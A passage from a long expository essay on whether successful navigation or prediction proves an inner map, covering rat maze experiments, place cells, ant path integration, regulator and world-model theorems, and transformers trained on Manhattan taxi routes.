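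The lamp is a less complete explanation than it seems. Duvelle and Grieves found that subjects clearly followed a visual cue in only 6 per cent of the experiments. The best evidence for the lamp comes from Wilson and Wilson (2018), *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, which tested people in a virtual version of the maze. Kim reports that with the lamp in place, path 6 was the most popular, and four of twenty people took it. Under diffuse light, one of twenty took path 6, while seven took path 9 or 10. Beaconing would produce this pattern, but the two conditions differed by only three people in how many took path 6.

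No other explanation for the original result has held up well. Tolman's rats came from unusual strains, bred for their performance in another maze, and had practised in that maze for 18 days. No later experimenter used the same strains, but Ritchie used a cross between them and found no significant preference for the shortcut. Duvelle and Grieves conclude that no single feature of the original explains the difference.

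The preference for neighbouring paths looks like a learned response, roughly "leave the table on this side". But untrained rats show some of this preference too, so part of it may come from the shape of the apparatus. Across all the experiments, Duvelle and Grieves found no preference for whichever neighbouring path was more likely to cross the old route, which counts against the suggestion that rats choose neighbouring paths to get back onto that route beyond the barrier.

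These failures remove the best-known evidence that rats have a map, but they aren't evidence that rats lack one. A rat facing eighteen strange paths may be more curious or frightened than hungry. It may have a map and not be using it, just as a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants may have knowledge it isn't using.

### Going to the same place or making the same turn

A simpler apparatus separates the two kinds of learning more clearly. The *cross-maze* has four arms: north, south, east and west. A rat always starts in the south arm and always finds food in the east arm. After training, it runs to the middle and turns right. It may have learned to turn right or to go to the east arm, and every correct run is consistent with both.

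To find out, the experimenter runs another transfer test, starting the rat from the north arm. The rat arrives at the middle facing south, so a right turn takes it west, and it has to turn left to go east, where it used to find food. Psychologists call going east *place learning* and going west *response learning*.

Tolman's group had used the cross-maze differently, starting rats from both ends during training and comparing two tasks. In one, the food stayed in the same arm, and in the other, it moved so that the same turn always led to it. The rats learned the first task much faster, and Tolman's group concluded that going to a place was the simpler and more primitive disposition. Other laboratories often found the opposite. According to Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, the argument lasted about a decade, until psychologists accepted that either kind of learning can dominate,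 depending on how long the animals train, what they can see from the maze and how aroused they are.

Going east from the north arm doesn't require a map, though the word "place" may suggest one. The rat may be heading for a window on the east side of the room. Ritchie, working in Tolman's laboratory, found that rats in a maze of this kind were heading toward their home cages, which were in the same room. When he took the cages away, their performance changed dramatically. The test therefore rules out a fixed turn, but the rat could still be following a cue in the room.

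### Two systems behind the same correct run

In *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate Nucleus with Lidocaine*, Packard and McGaugh (1996) ran the cross-maze test with part of some rats' brains temporarily silenced. They trained rats for a week to run from one start arm to one food arm, then tested them from the opposite arm on day 8. After another week of training, they tested them again on day 16. A few minutes before each test, they injected lidocaine, a local anaesthetic that briefly silences nearby neurons, into the hippocampus of one group and the caudate nucleus of another. The caudate nucleus is a structure deep in the brain that contributes to habits. Control rats received salt water in one of the same two places.

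| Injection before the test | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | went to the same place | made the same turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | no preference | made the same turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | went to the same place | went to the same place |

The top row shows a change of strategy that nobody could have seen in training, because the rats ran correctly from the usual start arm in both weeks. On day 8 the choice depended on the hippocampus. With the hippocampus silenced, the rats had no preference, so the habit of turning wasn't yet strong enough to determine their choice. By day 16 the choice depended on the caudate nucleus, and silencing the hippocampus made no difference.

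The result at the bottom right is the most informative. With the caudate nucleus silenced on day 16, the rats went back to choosing the place. They can't have learned the place during the test, which was a single run, so they must have already known it. The place system was still working after two weeks, but it no longer controlled the choice. An experimenter who had only the control rats' results from day 16 could easily have concluded, wrongly, that long training erases what a rat knows about places.

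A transfer test therefore shows only which of an animal's systems is in control at that moment. The same shift alone probably doesn't explain the failures with the eighteen paths, since Gentry's rats had no more training than Tolman's in the first experiment and still avoided the shortcut.

The injections show that going to the same place depends on the hippocampus, but not what form the knowledge there takes. The dependence would exist whether the hippocampus held a map or only helped the rat to recognise the view of the east arm. To find out, researchers have to record what the cells there do.

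### Cells that fire in particular places

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported neurons in the rat hippocampus that fire when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. One of these *place cells* may fire in the north-east corner of a box, whichever way the rat came in and whether or not the lights are on. Different cells fire for different places, so a researcher who records enough of them can tell where the rat is. Other researchers later found cells that track which way the head points, and *grid cells*, each of which fires at many evenly spaced spots across the floor.

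Place cells in the hippocampus make a map more plausible than behaviour alone did. A cell that keeps firing in the dark whenever the rat is in a particular corner isn't simply responding to the sight of that corner. But neighbouring cells don't stand for neighbouring places, so the cells' positions don't form a small floor plan. If there is a map, it probably depends on which cells tend to activate which others, with cells that prefer nearby places exciting each other more.

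Guest and Martin, in *Are Neurocognitive Representations 'Small Cakes'?*, think the map explains much less than neuroscientists suppose. Their title comes from Dretske's remark that a recipe for a cake can't list a cake among the ingredients, not even a small one. A paper map helps a person who can read maps. If a map in the hippocampus explains how a rat finds its way, something in the rat has to read it, and a reader that already understands maps is like the small cake in the recipe. Guest and Martin therefore treat place cells as one more thing a theory of navigation has to explain. They add that a match between recordings and the environment proves little. The temperature and dampness of a brick in an outside wall match the weather quite well, but hardly anyone would say the brick represents the weather.

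Nothing in the wall uses the brick's temperature, so the brick fails Gallistel's condition about use. The worry about a reader is less serious in principle. Machine A also had a reader, the rule that turned its count into a report, and nobody would call that rule intelligent. But someone could write that rule down, and Guest and Martin are right that neuroscientists can't yet do the same for the rat. They don't know how the rat connects its map to what it sees, or how it gets a route from the map.

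Intervening on place cells provides some of the missing evidence that animals use them. In 2020 Nick Robinson and colleagues used light to switch on specific place cells in mice running along a virtual track. When they activated the cells for the spot where the mice usually got a reward, the mice began licking for it even though they were elsewhere on the track. The experiment shows that mice use the activity that represents a particular place, but it doesn't show that they use the relations between places.

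Facchin goes further in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, arguing that nobody has observed a structural representation anywhere in the brain. On the account Facchin examines, an inner structure has to resemble its target and have parts that pair off one to one with parts of the target. It also has to guide action through that resemblance, even when the target isn't acting on the structure, and allow the animal to discover its errors.

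Some famous maps in the brain do badly on Artiga's test. The area that receives touch from the skin is laid out roughly like the body, so it looks like a map of the body. But in an experiment that Facchin describes, rats had infrared sensors connected to this area, and those whose connections ignored the layout took longer to learn to find infrared lights but eventually did it as well as the others. Once the rats had learned, their success didn't depend on the layout, so the layout fails the test.

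Facchin accepts that this argument doesn't apply to the hippocampus if what matters there is which cells activate which, because changing those connections would change what the rat does. A separate objection to place cells is that they also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events, so one cell stands for several things instead of being paired with one.

That would be decisive if the rest of the brain had to read each cell separately. Suppose one cell's activity goes up by 1 when the rat is at the door, another's goes up by 1 when it is at the window, and a smell of mint adds 1 to both. The first cell then has an activity of 1 both at the door without mint and at the window with mint, so it doesn't identify the place. But the first cell's activity minus the second's is always 1 at the door and −1 at the window, with or without mint. A weighted sum over mixed cells, like the one in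 a probe, can therefore recover the rat's location even when no single cell identifies it. Facchin argues that patterns across many cells fail the conditions too, but mixed responses in single cells don't show this, and Maley's thermometer gave us reason to drop the condition that everything must pair off one to one.

### What a new shortcut can prove

Because recordings leave room for doubt, many researchers still treat a new shortcut as the decisive test. An animal that takes a direct path it has never used can't be repeating a learned series of turns, but it could be doing several other things that don't require a map. Research on insects has done the most to identify these alternatives.

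*Unpacking the navigation toolbox* (Jeffery, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) ranks methods of navigation by how much spatial information they combine. Direct reactions to light or scent are at the bottom, followed by single ingredients, such as recognising a landmark or knowing a direction. Vectors, which combine a distance with a direction, rank higher, as do cognitive maps, in which an animal can in principle represent any location. Desert ants can do much of their navigating with single ingredients. They store views of the skyline, each with a direction of travel, and when they see one of these views they set off in its direction without knowing where they are.

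| Simpler method | How it can produce a shortcut | How to exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Beaconing | Something near the goal is visible, audible or smellable | Move or remove it |
| Matching the skyline | The view from the new place resembles a stored one | Release the animal where it can't see the familiar skyline |
| A remembered compass direction | The usual heading happens to lead to the goal | Release the animal where that heading leads elsewhere |
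| Adding up its own movements | The running total gives the way back | Carry the animal to the starting point |
| A familiar path | The animal has gone that way unobserved | Track all its earlier journeys |

Experiments on honeybees show why these controls matter. In 1986 James Gould caught bees as they left the hive for a feeding place, carried them in the dark to another spot and released them. They flew straight towards the feeding place along a line they had apparently never flown. Because they had been carried, they couldn't have found the way by keeping a running total of their own movements, and the heading they would have taken from the hive would have led them elsewhere. But they might have recognised landmarks from the release point. In 1991 Fred Dyer released bees down in a quarry, where they couldn't see the landmarks they knew from their usual flights. These bees flew in the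 compass direction that led from the hive to the feeding place, which was the wrong direction from the quarry.

Later experimenters tried to disable the compass too. Bees get direction from the sun, so they have to allow for the time of day. In 2014 James Cheeseman, Randolf Menzel and others kept bees under anaesthetic for six hours, which set back their internal clocks, and released them away from the hive. The bees first flew in the wrong direction, as expected if they had misread the sun, but then got home about as well as bees with normal clocks. Cheeseman and colleagues took this as proof of a map. Critics replied that the bees could have been matching the skyline. Skyline matching is the hardest method in the table to rule out, because distant hills look much the same from places hundreds of metres apart, so a stored view can be useful in a place the animal has never visited.

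Experiments with other animals have the same problem. In 2020 Lee Harten and colleagues reported that young fruit bats, which they had tracked since their first flights outdoors, took straight routes they had never flown before. The tracking is excellent evidence that the routes were new, but Kim thinks some unknown landmark might have guided the bats, as the lamp may have guided Tolman's rats.

An animal also needs very little stored information to find a new route. Suppose a bee remembers only that one feeding place is 300 metres north of the hive and another is 400 metres east. By subtracting one vector from the other, it can fly the 500 metres directly between them. By the definition used so far, the two vectors form a small structure-preserving representation, but they contain far less than a map of the countryside. A bee carried to an unknown spot can't use them without first working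 out where it is.

In *The cognitive map debate in insects*, Dhein (2023) argues that the two sides largely agree on what a map would be. Menzel's side holds that a bee combines what it has learned into one representation and consults it when deciding where to go. The other side, led by Rüdiger Wehner, who studies desert ants, holds that the information stays in separate processes for separate tasks, and that the insect weighs and pools their outputs without knowing where it is. The two men trained under the same teacher, and in 1990 they wrote together that neither ants nor bees have a map. Menzel later changed his mind. Dhein traces the dispute to different aims, methods and research traditions, including an old disagreement about how much behaviour is instinctive and how much is learned.

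Their disagreement resembles the one between machines A and B. If Wehner's separate processes produced the right course from any place to any other, they would have to distinguish all the places that a map distinguishes. No single shortcut, however new, could then decide between the two accounts. How the bee learns is more likely to decide between them. Suppose a bee discovers, on a flight from the hive, that a feeding place has moved. If it uses one representation, its courses to that place from everywhere else should change at once. If it relies on separate processes, the ones not used on that flight should still direct it to the old spot.

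## An ant returning to its nest: can behaviour prove a representation?

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* look for dead insects on bare ground with few landmarks. An ant wanders until it finds one, then runs home in a nearly straight line. One ant that Rüdiger Wehner's group tracked covered almost 600 metres on its way out and about 140 on its way back. Researchers who think behaviour alone can prove a representation often start from this return journey, because it is hard to explain unless something in the ant keeps track of its position.

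The usual explanation is *path integration*, which sailors call dead reckoning. The ant keeps a running sum of its movements, and the sum gives the direction and distance of the nest. Darwin proposed in 1873 that people in northern Siberia found their way like this, by keeping mental track of their turns and distances. *Finding the Way with a Noisy Brain* describes path integration as arguably the simplest navigation strategy that requires a neural representation of space.

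Here is a short trip from a nest at (0, 0), with distances east and north in metres:

| Leg | Movement | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| East | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| North | (0, 5) | (6, 5) |
| North-west | (−3, 3) | (3, 8) |
| South | (0, −4) | (3, 4) |

The ant has walked about 19 metres and is now 3 metres east and 4 metres north of the nest. Reversing both signs gives the way home, 3 metres west and 4 metres south, which is √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres in a straight line. The ant can forget all four legs if it remembers their final sum. "East" has to mean the same direction on every leg, so the ant also needs a fixed sense of direction, which it gets mainly from the sky.

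### Moving the ant and changing its legs

If an experimenter carries this ant 100 metres east, its running sum stays the same. It should therefore walk 3 metres west and 4 metres south, and look for the nest 100 metres east of the real one. Displaced ants do run in what would have been the right direction for about the right distance, and then start to search. In 1981 Wehner and Mandyam Srinivasan reported that a searching ant walks in loops of increasing size and keeps returning to the point where the search began. After an hour the loops cover about 10,000 square metres, but they are still centred on that point.

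There is nothing to see or smell at that point, and only the ant's own outward trip distinguishes it from any other. This test therefore rules out beaconing and most of the other simple methods that could have guided Tolman's rats or Gould's bees.

In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Wehner and Harald Wolf studied how the ants measure distance. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder. At the feeder they lengthened some ants' legs by gluing on pig bristles and shortened others' by cutting them, then let the ants walk home in a parallel channel. Ants with normal legs started searching for the nest after about 10 metres, ants on stilts after about 15, and ants on stumps after less than 6. When the altered ants later walked from the nest to the feeder and back on their altered legs, both groups searched at about 10 metres.

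The second test shows that the operation had not spoiled the ants' ability to get home. They made mistakes only when their stride on the way back differed from their stride on the way out. If a normal stride is 1 centimetre, a feeder 10 metres away is 1,000 steps from the nest, and an ant that takes 1,000 steps of 1.5 centimetres on the way back walks 15 metres. But the ants do more than count steps. Wehner's group had found in 2001 that ants that went to a feeder over artificial hills and returned over flat ground walked the horizontal distance home, not the longer distance over the hills.

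When the ant's stored distance no longer matches the distance home, it misses the nest by a predictable amount, like the navigator whose chart shows the port in the wrong place. The ant therefore passes Artiga's test for using an internal relation.

### Gallistel's argument for a stored sum

Gallistel considers dead reckoning an especially clear example of a functioning homomorphism, and he argues from the behaviour to the kind of memory the ant must have. The ant moves a little at a time, so its memory must hold the total of its earlier movements in a form to which the brain can add the next one. The total must also not shrink with time, or an ant that sat still would represent itself as getting closer to home.

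Gallistel thinks this is a problem for the standard neuroscientific account of memory, in which experience changes the strength of connections between neurons. Nobody has proposed how connection strengths could specify a place's coordinates in a form the brain can use in further calculations. He concludes that the brain must contain something like a computer's memory, which can store a value and read it out later, and that neuroscientists have yet to discover it.

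The first half of the argument is stronger than the second. It is hard to see how an ant could get home from an arbitrary trip without some lasting state that each movement updates. But neurons might maintain that state through a known mechanism. *Linking Cellular Mechanisms to Behavior* describes neurons that keep firing after their input has stopped, and explains how one such neuron could add up an animal's movements. If an animal moves north at 10 centimetres a second and east at 5 centimetres a second, after five seconds it will be 50 centimetres north and 25 centimetres east of its starting point. A neuron for each direction could hold these totals in its firing, without any change in the connections between neurons.

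Some critics therefore accept the stored sum but reject the demand for a new mechanism. They defend *connectionism*, which models the mind with networks of simple connected units. *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant* defends connectionist models of the ant, but grants that something like Gallistel's claim is probably right for more sophisticated kinds of thinking. Farquharson (2018) argues that Gallistel misrepresents connectionism by treating it as another system of symbols. The leak is also a weaker objection than it seems. If the stored total shrank by a known fraction every minute, a brain with a clock could correct for it, and the ant would still get home.

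### From correct homing to numbers

In *Formalising the role of behaviour in neuroscience*, Piantadosi and Gallistel (2024) state the first half of the argument mathematically. They give simple conditions under which an ant's ability to judge its distance from the nest would logically imply a neural structure isomorphic to the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on).

A bare channel is enough to show how an argument of this kind works. An ant walks out some number of steps, *n*. An experimenter moves it to an identical channel, where it turns round, walks back *n* steps and starts to search. Now make three assumptions:

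1. Nothing in the channel indicates distance, so what the ant does next depends only on its internal state.
2. The effect of a step on this state depends only on what the state was before the step.
3. However far the ant has walked, it searches at the right distance.

Let *q*ₙ be the ant's state after *n* steps. If *q*₃ and *q*₇ were the same state, the ant would search at the same distance after three steps as after seven, which contradicts the third assumption. The same argument applies to any two different numbers of steps, so each number has its own state. Each step takes the ant from *q*ₙ to *q*ₙ₊₁, so the states form a chain that has a first member, never loops back and never ends. Any such chain has the structure of the natural numbers. This structure includes addition, because four more steps always take the ant from *q*₃ to *q*₇, whatever the states are made of.

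In practice, an ant might be in any of many states after three steps, depending on how hungry or warm it is. The argument then applies to classes of states that lead to the same search behaviour, much as the Myhill-Nerode theorem applies to classes of histories.

Piantadosi and Gallistel similarly conclude that an organism that searches for its nest in the correct place must have structures isomorphic to two-dimensional coordinates under addition. Again, this is because the ant must treat some trips alike and others differently. After walking six metres east and then five north, it must be ready to search in the same place as if it had walked five north and then six east, and in a different place than if it had walked six east and four north. So there is one class of trips for each displacement from the nest. When one trip follows another, their displacements add up, and the classes combine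 in the same way.

This is much more than anyone could infer from the rat's lever or the pigeon's pictures. Given the conditions, any ant that gets home correctly must have the structure, just as any machine that correctly reports the walker's legal moves must distinguish the five positions.

### What "isomorphic to coordinates" leaves open

The conclusion does not imply that the ant stores the two numbers themselves. It could store a distance and an angle instead, which at the end of the trip in the table would be 5 metres and about 37 degrees east of north. The rule for adding a movement would be quite different, but it would lead the ant to the same place.

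In 2017 Thomas Stone and colleagues proposed a circuit for the bee's brain that uses neither format. A ring of cells, each with its own preferred compass direction, accumulates the insect's movement in each of these directions, and the pattern around the ring gives the way home. Even in the one-dimensional channel, the ant could track its steps with a substance in its brain that doubles with each step (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), instead of a count that goes up by one. Four more steps would then multiply the amount by 16, and multiplying these amounts has the same structure as adding the steps.

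In the summary of a 2025 talk that MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences published, Piantadosi describes his approach as a way to characterise the range of possible neural implementations and as a guide for analysing neural data. He does not claim to have identified a format.

A table with a separate entry for every trip would also satisfy the conditions, as machine B did, but an ant's brain, with a few hundred thousand neurons, has no room for one. If each step could go in one of four directions, there would be about 10²⁴ possible trips of forty steps, but only 1,681 places where they could end. The ant must therefore use the same stored state for most trips that end at the same place.

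### How much competence an ant has shown

The third assumption is the most doubtful because it covers every distance. An ant's brain is finite, so it can't have an endless chain of states, and beyond some distance the ant must start to confuse one number of steps with another. Even below that limit, researchers have tested only a small sample of distances.

Ants also make errors. If an ant always starts searching within 10 per cent of the right distance, it may start anywhere between 9 and 11 metres after a 10-metre walk, and anywhere between 10.8 and 13.2 metres after a 12-metre walk. A search that starts at 11 metres could therefore follow either walk. At most 23 distances between 1 and 100 metres can have ranges that never overlap. An experimenter who averages over many walks can separate distances that are closer together, but can never infer the whole series of natural numbers from the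 results.

Some of the errors are systematic. In 1988 Martin Müller and Wehner made ants walk 10 metres in one direction and then 5 metres in another. The ants headed home at an angle that was consistently off, by an amount that depended on how sharply the path had turned. Müller and Wehner concluded that ants don't add up their movements exactly but use an approximation that works well on ordinary trips. Real ants therefore don't fully meet the conditions of the theorem. They may have a structure that resembles coordinates under addition over the range in which they forage, and the errors could help to show how it differs.

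The first assumption also needs checking, as research on counting in bees shows. Bees can learn to choose whichever of two pictures has more items, or fewer, which looks like evidence that they represent numbers. But pictures with more items usually differ in other ways too, such as how finely light and dark alternate. *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks* presents a nine-neuron model that reproduces the bees' performance by responding only to this fineness of detail. Seven of the neurons detect the detail, one makes the choice and one adjusts the connections during training. The displaced ants are better evidence because nothing in the test field could have stood in for the distance.

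### Must every good regulator be a model?

The attempt to prove that successful behaviour requires an inner model predates this work on ants. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) presents a theorem about regulators. A regulator is anything that keeps some outcome steady despite disturbances. Under the theorem, any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates.

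Suppose a caretaker wants to keep a hall at the same temperature whatever the weather. On cold days, only the high heating setting works. On mild days, the low setting with the windows shut works as well as the high setting with the windows open. A caretaker who tosses a coin to choose between them is fully successful but needlessly complicated. The simplest successful caretaker always does the same thing in the same weather, so the caretaker's action is a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby called such a function a model.

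Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the theorem doesn't cover every good regulator, despite its title, because it leaves out the needlessly complicated ones. A more damaging objection is that the function can be constant. If the hall were so well insulated that one setting was right in all weathers, the simplest caretaker would never touch the controls, yet would still count as a model of the weather.

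Virgo and colleagues proved a theorem that does cover every good regulator, but it uses a different idea of a model. They describe an agent and its environment as two systems that affect each other step by step. An observer chooses which joint states of the two count as good, and the agent is a good regulator if there are starting states from which the pair never leaves the good ones. For each internal state of the agent, the observer lists the environment states that can accompany it while the pair stays in good states. They showed that an observer can always treat the list for the agent's current state as its beliefs about the environment. As the agent acts and receives input, these beliefs change as a consistent reasoner's would, except that the agent may also forget things.

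An ant that always gets home and whose sum is (3, 4) has only one place on its list. At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so its list never changes and contains every condition in which the door stays open. By the theorem, the doorstop has a model of its surroundings, but they call this model trivial and don't recommend taking it seriously. They also hold that a model of this kind belongs partly to the observer, who decides what to treat as the agent and what it is trying to do.

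Their theorem is sound, but it can't separate signs from structured representations, because everything that works passes. The ant differs from the doorstop in how much the list narrows and how it changes from moment to moment. Piantadosi and Gallistel get a stronger conclusion because they start from a much more demanding task.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation, because a machine can consult the world directly, and the world is its own best model. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues tried to prove that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals does need an internal representation.

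Richens and colleagues consider an environment with finitely many states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the probability of each next state depends on the current state and the action. The agent can see which state it is in, every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about now, next or eventually, or a choice between such sequences. Its *depth* is the length of its longest sequence. For every goal up to some depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's *failure rate*. Richens and colleagues recover the environment's probabilities from the agent's *policy*, the rule that gives its next action for each goal and history.

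Take a robot and a stiff door that opens on 30 per cent of pushes. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a choice. It can flash a green light and then push the door ten times, in which case it succeeds if the door opens at most *r* times. Or it can flash a red light and push ten times, and then it succeeds if the door opens more than *r* times. The chances of success are:

| *r* | Green: at most *r* openings | Red: more than *r* openings | Better choice |
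|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | red |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | green |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | green |

A robot that always makes the better choice switches from red to green when *r* reaches 3. That is the right point to switch only if the door's chance of opening is between about 0.26 and 0.36, so the experimenter has learned this range from the robot's choice of light, without testing the door or looking inside the robot. With a hundred pushes, the switching point would determine the chance to within about a hundredth. The estimate is less precise if the robot is less reliable. With a failure rate of 0.5, for example, the robot could also switch at 2 or 4.

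In general, if *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the estimate is wrong by at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the door, with a failure rate of 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and about 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001. But for a rare event that happens once in a thousand times, the permitted error at depth 101 is about 0.005. This is five times the event's probability, so the agent need not have learned about it at all.

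The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next state. Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of such an agent, even a perfect one, need not contain any usable information about the probabilities, because the agent only has to pick the best action, not work out how much better it is than the others.

They tested the method on a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. This result is encouraging, though the environment was very small.

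### Where the agent's knowledge comes from

The same procedure works for every agent and environment that meet the conditions, and its only input is the policy, so it can't be the source of the facts about this particular door. This answers a possible objection that the model is in the method and not in the agent. Li and colleagues raised a similar worry about probes.

A better objection concerns the word "contain", since Richens and colleagues state that they have proved only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. A robot that stored a separate answer for each question about the door would switch lights in the same place, but it would not meet Gallistel's standard. A complete table of answers would be impossibly large, as it would be for the ant. By the count in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*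 (Cifuentes, 2026), the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, and an environment like the simulated one already has far too many at depth one for any table. But the proof relies on only *n* goals for each probability it recovers, and a table of those could be fairly small.

Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't fully see which state they are in, provided that the failure rate is below one half. In another version, the agent chooses between only two sequences. For the door, these could be one push that opens it or a run of failed pushes. Three failures in a row have a probability of 0.7³ ≈ 0.34, which is higher than the 0.3 chance that one push opens the door, but four have a probability of only 0.24. A perfect robot therefore prefers the run of failures if it has three pushes or fewer, and the single opening if it has more. These preferences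 imply that the door's chance of opening is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

Cifuentes discusses an odd consequence of the extension to hidden states. Even if all states look the same to the agent, the theorem implies that a successful agent's policy contains the environment's probabilities. After its first choice, such an agent can move at random, since there is no time limit and it will eventually reach the right state. It may even achieve its goal without being able to tell. All its knowledge is in the first choice, between green and red, and it needs that knowledge only because the goals refer to states it can't see. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could succeed perfectly without knowing the environment.

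So the theorem doesn't explain how an agent comes to know its world. It assumes that the agent succeeds at these goals, which already requires that knowledge, and the proof shows how to extract it. This assumption is also hard to check. To find out whether a robot comes within 10 per cent of the best possible result, an experimenter has to know that result, which depends on the probabilities the method is supposed to recover.

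### Learning to predict the next word

Language models learn by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) asks which differences between states of the world a model must preserve to predict as well as possible. In the paper's theorem, each state has a code, which several states may share, and the prediction can depend only on the code and the preceding text.

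Suppose a training text consists of letters from two towns, half from each. After the words "the weather is", people in the dry town write "fine" 90 per cent of the time, and people in the wet town 50 per cent. If both towns have the same code, the best prediction is a 70 per cent chance of "fine". Each time the phrase comes up, the average loss is about 0.15 bits higher than with separate predictions for the two towns. Dalla Riva proved that this extra loss disappears if and only if the states that share a code lead to the same predictions in practically all contexts found in the training text.

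Perfect prediction therefore requires a model to distinguish any two states that the text distinguishes, but no others. If the letters never mentioned the weather, or anything else that differs between the towns, a perfect predictor could treat the towns as one and would then fail when asked about rain. A model may also ignore differences that rarely show up in the text. If the phrase about the weather made up one token in a thousand, ignoring the difference would raise the model's average loss by only 0.00015 bits per token, and pressure towards simplicity could easily outweigh that.

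Dalla Riva checked the formula on small collections of texts, including translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto*, with the languages serving as the states of the world. The extra loss matched the theorem exactly. But the theorem describes the best possible predictor and doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. A real language model also has to work out the state of the world from the text, because nobody gives it a code. Moreover, the theorem only requires the codes to differ, so they could be arbitrary labels whose relations don't match those among the towns. The ant needs more than that to add one movement to another.

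### Inferring what nobody has observed

Defenders of these arguments can reply that scientists always go beyond a finite set of observations and often infer things they can't see. People accept laws of physics that cover cases no one has measured. Likewise, they can argue, if path integration predicts where ants will search after trips of any shape, after being displaced, and when walking on stilts, then a running sum is the best explanation, and demanding proof for every possible trip would be unreasonable. Piantadosi and Gallistel accordingly look for the simplest mathematical description of an organism's states that also predicts its behaviour as well as possible.

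Gallistel supports this with a nineteenth-century dispute over the age of the earth. Geologists and Darwin thought the earth was extremely old. The physicist Lord Kelvin argued that they must be badly wrong, because no known source of heat could have kept the sun burning for more than 100 million years. Kelvin had no satisfactory theory of the sun's heat but was confident that known physics would provide one. Radioactivity, discovered in 1896, turned out to release heat that he could not have imagined. Gallistel thinks neuroscientists may be in Kelvin's position when they reject stored symbols because they know of no mechanism for them.

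This answers the demand for unlimited observation well. The evidence for a running sum doesn't depend on an infinite chain of states, and a wrong theory would probably have failed the experiments with displaced and altered ants. It answers the question of format much less well. The geologists were right that the sun had some unknown source of heat, but they could not have learned from rocks what it was. The source was nuclear fusion, not radioactivity, and physicists worked that out only in the 1930s. An ant's homing is similarly good evidence that it has a running sum and steers by it, but researchers will have to look in its brain to find out whether the sum is a pair of coordinates, an angle and a distance, or a pattern around a ring of cells.

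## A network that gives directions in Manhattan

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained neural networks on millions of Manhattan taxi rides, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. They asked whether a network that learns to predict the next turn also learns the street map. They had an advantage over researchers who study rats or ants, because they knew the whole map and could check a network's answer to any question posed as a route.

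The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A street here means a stretch from one intersection to the next in one of eight compass directions. Each training example lists labels for the start and the destination, then the direction taken along each street, then a marker for the end of the trip, such as "214, 3071, N, N, E, NE, end". The examples contain no coordinates, street names or labels for the intersections along the way.

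The researchers trained a separate transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on each of three sets of routes. The first set has 2.9 million routes, each the shortest path between the start and end points of a real taxi ride. For the second, they lengthened the streets at random to simulate traffic before finding the shortest paths, and repeated this with 50 traffic patterns to get 31 million routes. The third has 91 million random walks, in which the direction is chosen at random at every intersection and the stopping point counts as the destination.

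Vafa and colleagues then asked the networks for routes between pairs of start and destination that had not appeared in training. Between 96 and 99 per cent of the routes followed real streets to the requested destination, and 97 per cent of those from the shortest-path network were the shortest possible. Nearly all individual turns were legal. A linear probe could recover the current intersection from the activations more than 90 per cent of the time in every network. All three networks seemed to have learned the map, judging by the tests researchers had generally relied on.

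### How to score 99 per cent without looking

To explain why such scores are misleading, Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four that continues until the board is full. Players drop disks into seven columns, and a move is illegal only if the column is already full.

Suppose the board has 1,000 rows and a program picks a column at random. A column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 disks, so only about 0.7 per cent of all possible boards have a full column. On all the others, any column is a legal move. The program is therefore right in more than 99 per cent of states, like the machine that ignored the walker's moves on a long line.

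Legal turns are harder to guess in Manhattan. A typical intersection allows only two of the eight directions, and an untrained network picks a legal turn 3 per cent of the time. But many intersections allow the same turns. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) sorts 4,516 intersections by their legal turns into only 104 groups. A network that always identified the right group could always pick a legal next turn, even if it couldn't tell apart the forty or so intersections in an average group.

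### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues built two measures on the longer continuations that, by the Myhill-Nerode theorem, separate one state from another.

*Sequence compression* concerns different routes to the same state. On a regular grid, a driver who goes one block north and then one block east reaches the same corner as a driver who goes east and then north. If they have the same destination, any series of turns that is legal for one is legal for the other. A network that accepts "north, north, east" after the first route but rejects it after the second has treated one state as two. A state includes the destination as well as the current corner, because "end" is legal only at the destination, so this map has about 21 million states.

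*Sequence distinction* concerns routes that lead to different states, so some continuation must be valid after one route but not the other. On the board with 1,000 rows, suppose the first column holds 996 disks in one game and 997 in another, while the other columns are nearly empty in both. Any three moves can come next in either game, but four more disks in the first column will fit only in the game with 996. The program that picks columns at random misses every difference of this kind.

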